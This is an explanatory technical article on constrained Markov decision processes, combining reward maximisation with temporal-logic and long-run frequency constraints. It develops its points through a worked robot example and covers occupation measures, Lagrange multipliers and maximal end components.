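# Maximising reward under temporal-logic and long-run frequency constraints in Markov decision processes

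## What is being maximised, and what can a constraint say?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. At each step the process is in some state, a decision maker picks one of the actions available there, and the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s. Engineers now use it to plan robot missions, communication networks and maintenance schedules, and it underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. In the basic version, every action earns a numerical reward, and the task is to collect as much reward as possible.

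A constrained MDP has one quantity to maximise and bounds on others. Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook treats a single controller with several aims; its publisher, Routledge, lists low delay, low loss and high throughput among them. Later work added other kinds of constraint. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (Velasquez, Alkhouri and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot on Mars that must follow a rule about the order of events: whenever it meets ice, it must collect a sample and drop it off at a base. It must also follow a rule about proportions of time, spending at least 25% and at most 50% of its time in regions of interest. Křetínský's *LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis* (2021) had already combined both kinds of rule with a reward to maximise, and that combination is the subject here.

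### A robot with two places to earn

A robot small enough for pencil and paper will serve as the example throughout. It starts in a hall.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | left | 0 | workshop |
| Hall | right | 0 | quarry |
| Workshop | work | 10 | workshop |
| Workshop | leave | 0 | dock |
| Dock | return | 0 | workshop |
| Quarry | dig | 20 | quarry |

Each action in this MDP leads to a single state with certainty, which simplifies the arithmetic. In general, an action can lead to several states with given probabilities. The choice in the hall is final because the hall can't be reached again from either side.

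A policy is a rule for picking the next action. In the general definition, which Křetínský uses, the choice may depend on the whole history so far and may be random. A run is one infinite sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. The policy "go left, then work eight times, leave, return, and repeat" needs to count, and it always produces the same run. Each cycle lasts ten steps, eight of which give a reward of 10, so the robot averages a reward of 8 per step and is at the dock one step in ten. Another policy goes left and, whenever the robot is in the workshop, leaves with probability 1/9. Its runs vary and it doesn't need to count, but in the long run the robot still spends a tenth of its time at the dock and averages a reward of 8 per step.

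### Adding up reward that never ends

An infinite run can earn infinite reward, so "as much as possible" needs a definition. The commonest one in reinforcement learning is discounting. It multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1, and adds up the results:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and starting from the hall, digging forever earns a total discounted reward of 180, and working forever earns 90. A trip to the dock makes the robot miss two steps of reward from working. This reduces the 90 by 17.1 if the robot makes the trip on first reaching the workshop, but by only about 0.09 if it goes fifty steps later.

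Long-run average reward is the limit, as T grows, of the total reward over the first T steps divided by T, so it weights early and late steps equally. Digging scores 20, working scores 10, and a single trip to the dock does not change the average, whenever it happens.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, argue for using the average in tasks that never end, because discounting favours the short term. Pushing γ close to 1 reduces that bias but makes learning slow and unstable, and how close it must be depends on dynamics that the learner does not know. Their case seems right for requirements about what happens for ever. But no finite stretch of behaviour affects the long-run average, so a robot that shuttles uselessly between workshop and dock for a million steps and then works for ever still scores the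 maximum of 10.

The limit may also fail to exist. Suppose the robot alternates between a block of pure work and a block of pure shuttling, each ten times as long as everything before it. Its average swings forever between about 9.2 and 0.8. The usual convention is to use the limit inferior, the lowest value the average keeps returning to, which here is about 0.8. Křetínský computes it on each run and then takes the expectation over runs. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, take the expectation first and then the limit inferior. The two orders give the same value when the averages converge. When they don't, Křetínský's value may be lower but is never higher.

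### Bounds on cost, on formulas and on time

The oldest kind of constraint attaches a cost to each state and action and bounds the expected total, discounted or averaged in the same way as reward. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the discounted version and combines several costs into one with fixed weights. Such bounds suit fuel, wear or delay, where small differences are tolerable, but are poorly suited to absolute requirements. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, point out that it is hard to find a threshold that guarantees that an unsafe state is never visited, or that a target always is. With γ = 0.9, for example, one visit to an unsafe state of cost 1 at step 50 adds only 0.005 to the discounted total, so any positive threshold allows a visit that comes late enough. A threshold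 of exactly zero rules out the unsafe state, but no discounted threshold of this kind can force the robot to keep returning to a place for ever.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can state such requirements directly. States carry labels such as "dock" or "ice", and a formula is true or false of a whole run, depending on the labels along it. Besides "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), the logic has two basic operators:

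- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds from the next step on.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some point, now or later, and φ holds at every step before that point.

Two more operators are defined from these. F φ ("eventually") abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, meaning that φ never fails. Operators can be nested, as in GF dock, the formula the robot has to satisfy. It applies "always" to "eventually dock", so at every moment another visit to the dock lies ahead, which means the robot visits the dock infinitely often.

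A policy produces runs at random, so it satisfies a formula φ with some probability P(φ), and the constraint is P(φ) ≥ θ for a chosen minimum θ. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives the example of surveillance drones that must return to base for inspection and charging. An operator may choose θ below 1, accepting some risk of losing a drone, if the mission gains enough in return.

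The remaining kind of requirement, a steady-state constraint, bounds the long-run share of time the process spends in states with a given label. Akshay, Bertrand and colleagues, in *The steady-state control problem for Markov decision processes*, studied an exact version, asking whether any policy has a long-run distribution equal to a given target distribution over states. They assumed an ergodic MDP, in which every policy keeps returning to every state. The robot's MDP is not ergodic, because the robot leaves the hall for good after one step and can never leave the quarry. Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, dropped the assumption but considered only certain memoryless policies. One application they list is aircraft maintenance, where the long-run failure rate of components must stay below a small threshold.

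Křetínský's definition works for every MDP and every policy. A constraint consists of a label p, a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u. The definition averages the probability that p holds at step t over the first T steps. As T grows, the limit inferior of this average must be at least ℓ and the limit superior at most u. For example, the robot must be at the dock at least a share ℓ of the time. Because the definition averages probabilities, this share is an average over runs as well as over time.

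### Order without frequency, frequency without order

Formulas and time shares express different demands, as three short formulas about a label *a* show.

| Formula | True of a run when | Share of time in a on such a run |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬a (always avoid a) | a never occurs | 0 |
| F a (eventually reach a) | a occurs at least once | anything from 0 to 1 |
| GF a (visit a infinitely often) | a keeps coming back | anything from 0 to 1 |

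The last row contains a zero because the robot can keep visiting the dock for ever at longer and longer intervals. Suppose it goes there after one step of work, then after two more, then after four, eight and so on. After a million steps it has made only about twenty visits, so the share of steps spent at the dock falls towards zero while the average reward climbs towards 10. Křetínský gives a randomised variant, in which the policy makes the detour with probability 1/n, where n is the length of the history so far. With probability 1, the detours go on for ever and their frequency tends to zero.

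In the other direction, a run's long-run shares do not fully determine which formulas it satisfies. A positive share implies infinitely many visits on that run, but a share of zero does not imply avoidance. A robot can drive through a forbidden room once, or once each time the elapsed time doubles, without changing its long-run share. Shares also do not record the order of visits. Compare the earlier cycle (eight steps of work, then one trip to the dock) with a cycle of sixteen steps of work and then two trips back to back. In both, the robot is at the dock a tenth of the time and earns 8 per step. The formula G(dock → XX ¬dock), "two steps after the dock, the robot is not at the dock again", is true of the first cycle and false of the second.

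Alur, Degorre and colleagues proved in *On Omega-Languages Defined by Mean-Payoff Conditions* that some conditions on long-run averages are not ω-regular, meaning that no finite automaton can check them on an infinite sequence. Every LTL property is ω-regular, so LTL cannot express these conditions either. Their motivating example is a network that loses messages. "No message is ever lost" and "infinitely many messages arrive" are ω-regular, but "the number of lost messages is negligible" is not.

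Finite automata cannot check long-run averages. In one example, the letter a counts +2, the letter b counts −1, and the long-run average must be at most zero. A sequence that repeats n a's followed by 2n b's averages exactly zero, so it meets the constraint. If n exceeds the number of states, an automaton that accepts this sequence must return to an earlier state while reading each block of a's. It therefore also accepts the sequence with extra a's in every block, even though the average is then above zero.

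For the opposite direction they take the property "b occurs infinitely often" and any device that assigns payoffs as it reads. The device has a loop that reads only a's and another loop, from the same state, that reads at least one b. One possible sequence follows the a-loop once and then the b-loop, the a-loop twice and then the b-loop, and so on, adding one more a-loop each time. This sequence contains infinitely many b's, but its average payoff tends to that of the a-loop alone, so no condition on averages can distinguish it from a sequence that eventually contains only a's. The example of the robot that visits its dock ever more rarely relies on the same fact.

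The two notations can express the same constraint for states that the process can never leave, such as the robot's quarry. The probability of ever reaching the quarry equals the expected share of time spent there, because a run that reaches it stays. Wagner and colleagues use this equality to turn constraints on reaching a set of states into constraints on average reward. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) reformulates the task of reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard in a similar way.

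Frequency bounds can also be written into the logic itself. Plain LTL can require a network service to shut down for maintenance infinitely often, but it cannot limit how often. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt and Krčál, 2015) adds an operator Gᵖ, which holds when its formula is true from at least a fraction p of the positions along a run. With p = 0.95, it can require the rule "every query gets an answer at the next step" to hold at least 95% of the time. Such operators need care, because earlier logics with a frequency version of "until" made most of the interesting questions undecidable. Křetínský keeps the formula in ordinary LTL and states the frequency bounds separately, which keeps the computation simple but rules out bounds on how often a complicated formula holds.

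Reward can also make up for part of what a formula leaves open. In an example from *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023), a robot must visit certain laboratories infinitely often, and one of them is dirty, so each visit there incurs a decontamination fee. The formula forces these visits but sets no deadline for them, so without a reward for making them, the robot does best by putting them off.

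Temporal-logic formulas and long-run frequency constraints do not control how quickly the process settles into its long-run pattern. *Fast Mixing Steady-State Control in Markov Decision Processes* looks for the policy that makes the process approach a given distribution fastest.

### The combined problem

Křetínský's problem puts these pieces together. Over all policies, maximise the expected long-run average reward subject to

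- P(φ) ≥ θ for an LTL formula φ,
- ℓ ≤ share of time in p ≤ u for each frequency bound (p, ℓ, u),
- and, if wanted, expected long-run average reward ≥ R.

A threshold R on the reward being maximised never changes which policy is best. It turns the task into a yes-or-no question of whether any policy can meet the specification and earn at least R.

*MULTIGAIN 2.0* (Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that answers such queries. The demonstration uses a three-by-three grid in which two cells are on fire and one holds a watering can. The agent starts in a cell marked "home" and earns 1 for each step on a burning cell. It must not enter the fire before fetching the can, which is an "until" formula, and must spend at least 25% of its time at home. The tool returns a maximum of 0.5, so the agent can fight fires on half of all steps. In the tool's notation, the robot's two constraints,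 with θ = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, are `P>=1 [G F "dock"]` and `S>=0.1 ["dock"]`.

Combining the objective and constraint into one formula and maximising its probability would be a different problem. Xuan and Wang, whose objective is itself a formula, note that maximising the probability of "objective and constraint" does not guarantee that the constraint reaches its required probability. For the robot, let the objective be "reach the quarry" and the constraint "visit the dock infinitely often". No run does both, so the conjunction has probability 0 under every policy, and maximising it does not favour any of them. With the constraint P(GF dock) ≥ 0.9 instead, the best policy is to go right with probability 0.1 and otherwise go left and keep visiting the dock.

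With average reward as the objective again, the formula and the frequency bound turn out to cost the robot quite different amounts.

| Constraints | Best average reward | A policy that earns it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | go right and dig |
| P(GF dock) ≥ 1 | 10 | go left, visit the dock ever more rarely |
| dock share ≥ 0.1 | 16 | go right with probability 0.8; otherwise go left and shuttle without working |
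| both | 8 | go left, work eight times, visit the dock, repeat |

The value 16 comes from averaging over runs. One run in five spends half its time at the dock, which makes a tenth overall, and the other four earn 20 per step and never visit the dock. This policy violates the formula, which must hold with probability 1, because runs that enter the quarry can never leave. Once the robot has to go left, every dock visit takes two steps that earn no reward, so spending a tenth of the time at the dock leaves at most eight steps in ten for work. The robot can then just meet a reward threshold of R = 8, but not R = 9. No policy can meet a dock-frequency bound ℓ above 0.5, because the robot has to leave the dock after every step it spends there.

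## Why use a constraint instead of a penalty in the reward?

The robot's designer could add a bonus to the reward for every visit to the dock, instead of bounding the share of time spent there, and let the robot maximise the total. Adding bonuses for wanted behaviour and penalties for unwanted behaviour leaves an ordinary MDP with a single reward, which standard methods can solve. Constraints are needed because the right bonus does not always exist.

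Suppose the robot is already in the workshop and the designer wants it at the dock for a fifth of the time. Let f be the long-run share of steps at the dock. Each visit costs two unpaid steps, so f can be at most ½ and the robot earns 10(1 − 2f) per step. A bonus of μ per visit changes the average to

10(1 − 2f) + μf = 10 + (μ − 20)f.

This is a straight line in f, so unless it is flat, its maximum is at one end. For μ below 20, the best share is 0. For μ above 20, it is ½, and the robot shuttles without ever working. At exactly 20, every share gives the same total of 10, so the reward doesn't favour f = 0.2 over any other share. Changing the reward for work or penalising departures doesn't help, because any fixed rewards on these three actions give another straight line. Under the constraint f ≥ 0.2, the best share is f = 0.2, with an average reward of 6.

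Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same jump in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the area between them. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which is the most it can spend there. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy is optimal.

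The critical bonus also depends on what other rewards the robot can reach. A robot that starts in the hall can earn 20 per step in the quarry, while pure shuttling earns μ/2, so the critical bonus for this robot is μ = 40. With a bonus of 30, a robot that starts in the workshop spends half its time at the dock, while one that starts in the hall goes to the quarry and never docks. A constraint that the robot spend a fifth of its time at the dock means the same thing for both starting points.

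### Choosing frequencies first

The classical theory of constrained MDPs treats the frequencies as the unknowns and derives the policy from them. In *Steady-State Policy Synthesis in Multichain Markov Decision Processes*, Atia, Beckus and colleagues trace the idea to work by Manne and De Ghellinck in 1960, and credit Derman (1970) and Altman (1999) with developing it for constrained problems.

For discounted reward, the occupation measure of a policy gives each state-action pair the weight

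x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(the policy is in s and takes a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. Multiplying each weight by the reward of its pair and summing gives (1 − γ) times the policy's expected discounted reward, and the same holds for costs. Both are therefore linear in x, although they are not linear in the policy's action probabilities. Let β(s) be the probability of starting in s, let c be the cost and let C be the most the expected discounted cost may come to. The constrained problem is then a linear programme, a type of problem for which fast general solvers exist:

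- maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) β(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s,
- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) C,
- and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The second line requires the weight on each state to equal the weight that starts there plus the weight that flows in from elsewhere. The corresponding policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σₐ x(s, a). It never visits states with zero weight, so any action will do there.

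Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why considering only memoryless policies loses nothing. Any policy, even one that depends on history, has an occupation measure x. Dividing x(s, a) by the sum of x(s, ·) over all actions gives a memoryless policy whose occupation measure solves the same balance equations as x. For a fixed memoryless policy and γ < 1, those equations have only one solution, so the two policies have the same occupation measure and therefore the same expected rewards and costs. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the method to countably infinite state spaces and shows how to approximate the resulting infinite programme by finite ones.

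The robot starts in the workshop, with γ = 0.9. Each step away from the dock has a cost of 1, and the expected discounted total cost may be at most 8. A robot that never docks has a total cost of 10. The weights on working, leaving and returning are w, l and d. The balance equation at the dock gives d = 0.9l, the weights sum to 1, and the cost bound requires d ≥ 0.2. The best solution meets the bound exactly, with d = 0.2, l ≈ 0.222 and w ≈ 0.578. The policy therefore leaves the workshop with probability 0.222/0.8 = 5/18 and earns a discounted total reward of about 57.8, compared with 100 for uninterrupted work.

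With long-run frequencies in place of discounted ones, the dock equation becomes d = l. A share of 0.2 then means leaving with probability 0.2/0.8 = ¼, for an average reward of 6. Reading the policy off the frequencies is less reliable here, though. If the robot starts in the hall and must keep a dock share of 0.1, the best frequencies are 0.8 for digging and 0.1 each for leaving and returning. The hall has frequency zero because the robot spends only one step there, so division can't determine what the robot should do in the hall, even though the rest of the run depends on that choice. More generally, Kallenberg had noticed by 1983 that in MDPs with several regions that the process can't leave, the policy read off the solution may have different frequencies from the solution itself. Later programmes add variables for passing through temporary states like the hall, and can also include a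 temporal-logic formula.

### The multiplier is a price

A constraint and a bonus are more closely related than the jump at μ = 20 suggests. Pay the robot μ only for dock time beyond the required fifth, and charge it at the same rate for any shortfall. Its average becomes

L(f, μ) = 10(1 − 2f) + μ(f − 0.2).

This is the Lagrangian of the constrained problem, with Lagrange multiplier μ. For a general MDP, the Lagrangian is the policy's expected reward minus μ times the amount by which its expected cost exceeds C.

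If a policy meets the constraint, its L is at least its plain reward, because μ and f − 0.2 are both at least zero. The maximum of L over all f is therefore an upper bound on the constrained optimum for every μ ≥ 0. This maximum occurs at f = 0 or f = ½, so it is the larger of 10 − 0.2μ and 0.3μ. The bound is 8 at μ = 10 and 9 at μ = 30. It is lowest at μ = 20, where it equals the constrained robot's reward of 6.

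The lowest upper bound equals the optimum in this example, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) establishes the same equality for constrained reinforcement learning in general. Expected reward isn't a concave function of the policy, and problems without that property often have a gap between the two values. In the finite discounted case there is no gap, because the objective and constraints of the linear programme are linear in the occupation measure.

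The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reward falls as the constraint tightens. With a required dock share ℓ, the robot in the workshop earns 10 − 20ℓ per step, so the multiplier is 20, and raising ℓ from 0.20 to 0.21 lowers its reward by 0.2 per step. Economists call this rate a shadow price. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains it through its units: the multiplier on a power limit is the saving from one more kilowatt, for small changes. A constraint with room to spare has multiplier zero. An example is a rule that the robot may spend at most 30% of its time at the dock, since time there already lowers its reward.

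*CLAUSE* (2025) applies this idea to a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph under limits on subgraph size, interaction steps and tokens. Each multiplier is an estimate of how much accuracy would improve if the corresponding limit were raised by one unit. A designer can use these estimates to decide which limit is worth trying to relax.

### Why the right price does not give the right policy

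Adding a penalty with the correct weight, μ = 20, to the robot's reward and solving the ordinary MDP does not single out the constrained solution, f = 0.2. The robot's reward is linear in f, so at that weight every share gives the same penalised reward. The method does work in some problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) has a small example: minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1. The correct weight is 2, and because x² is curved, x² + 2(1 − x) has its only minimum at x = 1, the constrained solution.

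Szepesvári gives a general reason to expect such ties. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, but a constrained one may have no such solution. If a constrained problem needs randomness, putting the constraint into the reward still leaves a deterministic policy among the optimal ones, and that policy doesn't solve the constrained problem. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy earns zero on average, but only the uniform one is safe if the opponent can change. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that some fixed penalty or bonus will always work the "scalarization fallacy", and notes an exception for thresholds near the extremes. For example, if the robot had to spend half its time at the dock, the most that is possible, any bonus above 20 would work.

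One possible fix is to adjust the bonus over time. It starts at zero, rises while the dock share is too low and falls while the share is too high. The robot works until the bonus passes 20, then shuttles until the bonus drops below 20, and repeats this cycle. Over time it spends 40% of the steps in shuttling phases and 60% in working phases, which gives a dock share of 0.2 and a reward of 6. But neither phase satisfies the designer's request by itself, so stopping the procedure and keeping the current policy doesn't satisfy it either.

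Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the multiplier while the agent operates and include it in the state, so that it tracks how much more time the agent needs to spend at the dock. They tested this on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, of 200,000 steps each, met the requirements.

### Safe Delivery

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which penalties seem to go wrong. A packet has to travel safely from one computer to another. Under policy 1, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. Under policy 2, a hacker steals the packet with probability p, and otherwise it arrives untouched. The formula is G safe, "always be safe". Policy 1 satisfies it with probability 0 and policy 2 with probability 1 − p, so policy 2 is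 the right choice.

Suppose the designer wants average costs to produce the same choice. Let R be the cost per step once the packet has been received, and S the cost per step once it has been stolen. Policy 1 always ends in receipt, so its average cost is R. Policy 2 has an average cost of pS + (1 − p)R, which is lower than R only if S is less than R. The designer therefore has to assign a higher cost to receiving the packet than to having it stolen.

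The algebra is correct, but it depends on assigning costs only to the two end states. Both policies can end in the same "received" state, which does not record whether anyone read the packet on the way. This can be fixed by adding one bit of state that records whether the packet has passed through the hacker's node. The cost per step is then 1 if the packet was stolen or was read before being received, and 0 if it was received unread. Policy 1 then has an average cost of 1 and policy 2 has an average cost of p, so policy 2 is better for every p below 1.

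A one-off penalty for passing through the hacker's node also works if rewards are discounted and the penalty is large enough. It doesn't work with long-run averages, because a one-off penalty has no effect on them. For the discounted case, suppose γ = 0.9, p = 0.1, each step after a theft carries a penalty of 1, and reading and theft happen at the same step. Discounted to that step, the expected penalty from theft is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so any penalty above 1 for passing through the node rules out policy 1.

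So the example is a weaker case against cost functions in general than it looks. It does show that the designer has to notice which fact about the past matters and add it to the state. Voloshin and colleagues' other example is a robot that must walk between an office and a coffee room forever. They say that extra state would make a cost function work there, but that building it by hand takes labour and expertise. A formula comes with an automaton that supplies the extra state automatically, which seems the better argument for using a formula.

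Extra state can also fix the dock bonus. The designer can give the robot a reward of 30 for a dock visit, but only if it has worked at least three steps since the last one. Three working steps and a visit average (30 + 30)/5 = 12 per step. Four working steps and a visit average 11.7, never visiting gives 10, and visiting sooner earns no bonus. The best policy therefore has a dock share of exactly 0.2. But the designer had to work out the answer, three steps of work per visit, before writing the reward.

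The formula G safe also has a drawback here, because it counts an overheard packet as no better than a lost one. If p were 0.99, policy 2 would still rank higher under the formula, even though it loses 99 packets in 100. A sender who would rather have a message overheard than lost needs penalties in the reward, or a different formula.

### Requirements and preferences

Voloshin and colleagues complain more broadly that real tasks mix requirements with preferences, and a single cost function doesn't distinguish between them. Designers then add small rewards along the way to guide the learner, but the learner can end up collecting these rewards instead of doing the task. The robot with a bonus of 21 does this, shuttling for ever and never working, because the designer set the docking bonus slightly too high.

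Finding a good weight can also take a lot of computation. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties in deep learning wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. In one of their examples, reaching a required sparsity of 50% in a neural network took seven full training runs with different penalty weights. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried twenty penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. An adjustable multiplier hit it for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid, and reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. In their networks, unlike in finite MDPs, the lack of convexity also means that the constrained solution may not be optimal for any penalty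 weight, even as one of several tied optima.

Their argument about accountability applies directly to MDPs. An inspector can check the requirement "at least 20% of the time at the dock", and lowering it to 15% is visibly a change to the requirement. Cutting a penalty weight from 3 to 2 may relax the requirement just as much, but it looks like routine tuning.

The case for penalties is strongest when nobody knows what the threshold should be. It may be hard to justify requiring the robot to spend 20% of its time at the dock rather than 19%. If each missed visit causes wear that costs the owner 15, then the right bonus for docking is 15, and the robot should not dock, because each visit loses 20 in wages. A constraint would make it dock anyway. Ramirez and colleagues accept this argument for soft preferences and for proxies with no clear limit, where a hard bound would be more precise than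 the problem justifies. A threshold can also be impossible to meet, as any dock share above ½ is, whereas a penalised problem always returns some policy.

A more principled defence of scalar reward is Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly what conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for anyone who starts from a problem with bounds on expected values. The dock example supports him if the states are fixed, but not if the designer may add memory.

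Constrained solutions can also be hard to use in practice, because they may need to choose actions at random. Szepesvári notes that customers and regulators may not accept a system that does this, and that ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder. Deciding whether any deterministic memoryless policy meets the bounds is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases. Eugene Feinberg proved this using a map of N towns. A bound on discounted visits can force a traveller to return home exactly every N steps. Without memory or randomness, the traveller can do this only by following a tour that visits every town once, and such tours are famously hard to find.

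*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that when the bounds apply to expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the process has reached. For example, the robot that starts in the hall and needs a dock share of 0.1 shuttles without working on the one run in five that goes left. From the workshop it could meet the same bound and earn 8 per step, but it gives up that reward to make up for the runs that go to the quarry.

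The same policy shows the weakness of bounds on expected values when safety is at stake, because it satisfies the constraint although most runs never reach the dock. A larger penalty or a better-chosen multiplier does not fix this, since both work with the same averages. A designer who cares about each run needs a different kind of constraint. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) distinguishes between bounds on an expectation, bounds that must hold with a given probability, and bounds that must hold almost surely.

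## Which requirements can be kept up for ever?

The robot's long-run behaviour alone determines whether it docks infinitely often and what share of its time it spends at the dock. In a finite MDP, the robot can stay for ever only within certain sets of states and actions, and these sets determine which of these requirements a policy can meet.

An end component is a set of states, together with at least one action for each of them, such that

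- none of these actions can lead outside the set, even with a tiny probability, and
- the process can get from any state in the set to any other using these actions alone.

The robot's MDP has four end components. The first is the quarry with the action "dig", and the second is the workshop with "work". The third is the workshop and dock with "leave" and "return", and the fourth adds "work" to the third.

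Under any policy, the state-action pairs that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Suppose a run infinitely often uses an action that has positive probability p of leading to some state s′. The chance that the action fails to lead to s′ n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so with probability 1 the run also visits s′ infinitely often. The recurring actions therefore can't lead outside the recurring states. From some step on, the run uses only the recurring pairs and returns to each infinitely often, so these pairs must connect every recurring state to every other. Exceptions are possible, just as a fair coin could land heads on every toss, but together they have probability 0.

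Conversely, a policy that has entered an end component can pick at random among the component's actions. It then stays in the component for ever and, with probability 1, uses each of these actions infinitely often. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, credit this result to Luca de Alfaro's 1997 thesis.

If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, because the process can cross from one to the other through that state (*An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games*, 2011). Maximal end components (MECs), those not contained in a larger one, therefore never overlap. It follows that almost every run eventually stays in exactly one MEC. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, cite a 1998 paper by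 Courcoubetis and Yannakakis for this fact.

### Finding the MECs

The classical algorithm follows the definition closely.

1. Draw an arrow from each state to every state that one of its actions can lead to. Split the graph into strongly connected components, the largest groups in which every state can reach every other.
2. In each component, delete the actions that might lead out of it.
3. Delete any state that has no actions left, then any action that might lead to a deleted state, and repeat until nothing changes.
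4. A component that lost nothing in steps 2 and 3 is a MEC. Go back to step 1 with whatever remains of the others.

For the robot, step 1 gives three components: the hall, the workshop with the dock, and the quarry. Both of the hall's actions lead out of it, so the hall is removed. The other two components keep all their states and actions, so they are the MECs.

A small change to the example shows why the algorithm has to repeat. Suppose "leave" reaches the dock with probability 0.99 and otherwise drops the robot into a ditch it can't get out of. The workshop and dock still form a strongly connected component, but step 2 now deletes "leave". In the next round nothing leads from the workshop to the dock, so they are separate components. "Return" then leads out of the dock's component, and the dock has no actions left once it is deleted. The remaining MECs are the workshop with "work", the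 quarry and the ditch. No policy can now visit the dock infinitely often with positive probability, because each trip carries a 1% risk of ending in the ditch. The robot has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

*Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) proves the method correct using two facts that hold after every round. Each remaining candidate is strongly connected, and each end component lies inside one candidate or one MEC already found.

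Recomputing the components so often is slow. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) gave the best known bound as the smaller of n² and m^1.5 steps, up to a constant factor. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) reduced this to nearly linear expected time by updating the components after each deletion instead of recomputing them.

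Algorithms with better worst-case bounds aren't always faster in practice. For very large models, tools store whole sets of states as compressed diagrams. Bansal and Singh (2025) report in *INTERLEAVE* that the classical algorithm outperformed theoretically faster ones in an earlier comparison of such tools. Their own version has the same worst-case bound as the classical one, but it deletes actions that can't belong to any MEC while it is still searching for components. On 368 benchmark models, with a limit of 240 seconds each, it solved 19 more than the classical algorithm. On the 149 models that both solved, it was 3.81 times as fast on average.

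The algorithm uses only whether each transition probability is zero, so a learner can identify the MECs from samples before it has accurate estimates of the probabilities. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) gives a polynomial-time version for robust Markov chains, which specify a set of possible transition probabilities instead of exact ones.

### From a formula to an automaton

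For the formula GF dock, it is enough to know which MEC contains the dock. But many formulas depend on the order of events, and for these the current state doesn't hold enough information. Voloshin and colleagues write the task "go between office and coffee room for ever" as GF(office ∧ XF coffee), which means that infinitely often the robot is in the office and later reaches the coffee room. If a corridor joins the two rooms, the robot's position in the corridor doesn't determine which room it should visit next.

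A Büchi automaton can track this. It has finitely many states, reads the labels along a run one at a time, and accepts the run if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often. Three states are enough here. The automaton moves from "office next" to "coffee next" when the robot is in the office, and from "coffee next" to "done" when the robot is in the coffee room. From "done", the accepting state, it moves to "coffee next" if the robot is in the office and to "office next" otherwise.

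Each state of the product MDP pairs a place with an automaton state. The robot still chooses the moves, and the automaton state changes according to the labels. If the robot starts in the office, it can reach five of the nine pairs.

| Robot is in | Automaton state | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|---|
| office | coffee next | corridor, coffee next |
| corridor | coffee next | office, coffee next; or coffee room, done |
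| coffee room | done | corridor, office next |
| corridor | office next | office, coffee next; or coffee room, office next |
| coffee room | office next | corridor, office next |

The corridor appears in two pairs, one for each destination, so a policy that depends only on the current pair can send the robot the right way. All five pairs can reach one another, so they form a single MEC, which contains the accepting pair. A policy that stays inside this MEC can still violate the formula, for example by moving the robot back and forth between the office and the corridor for ever.

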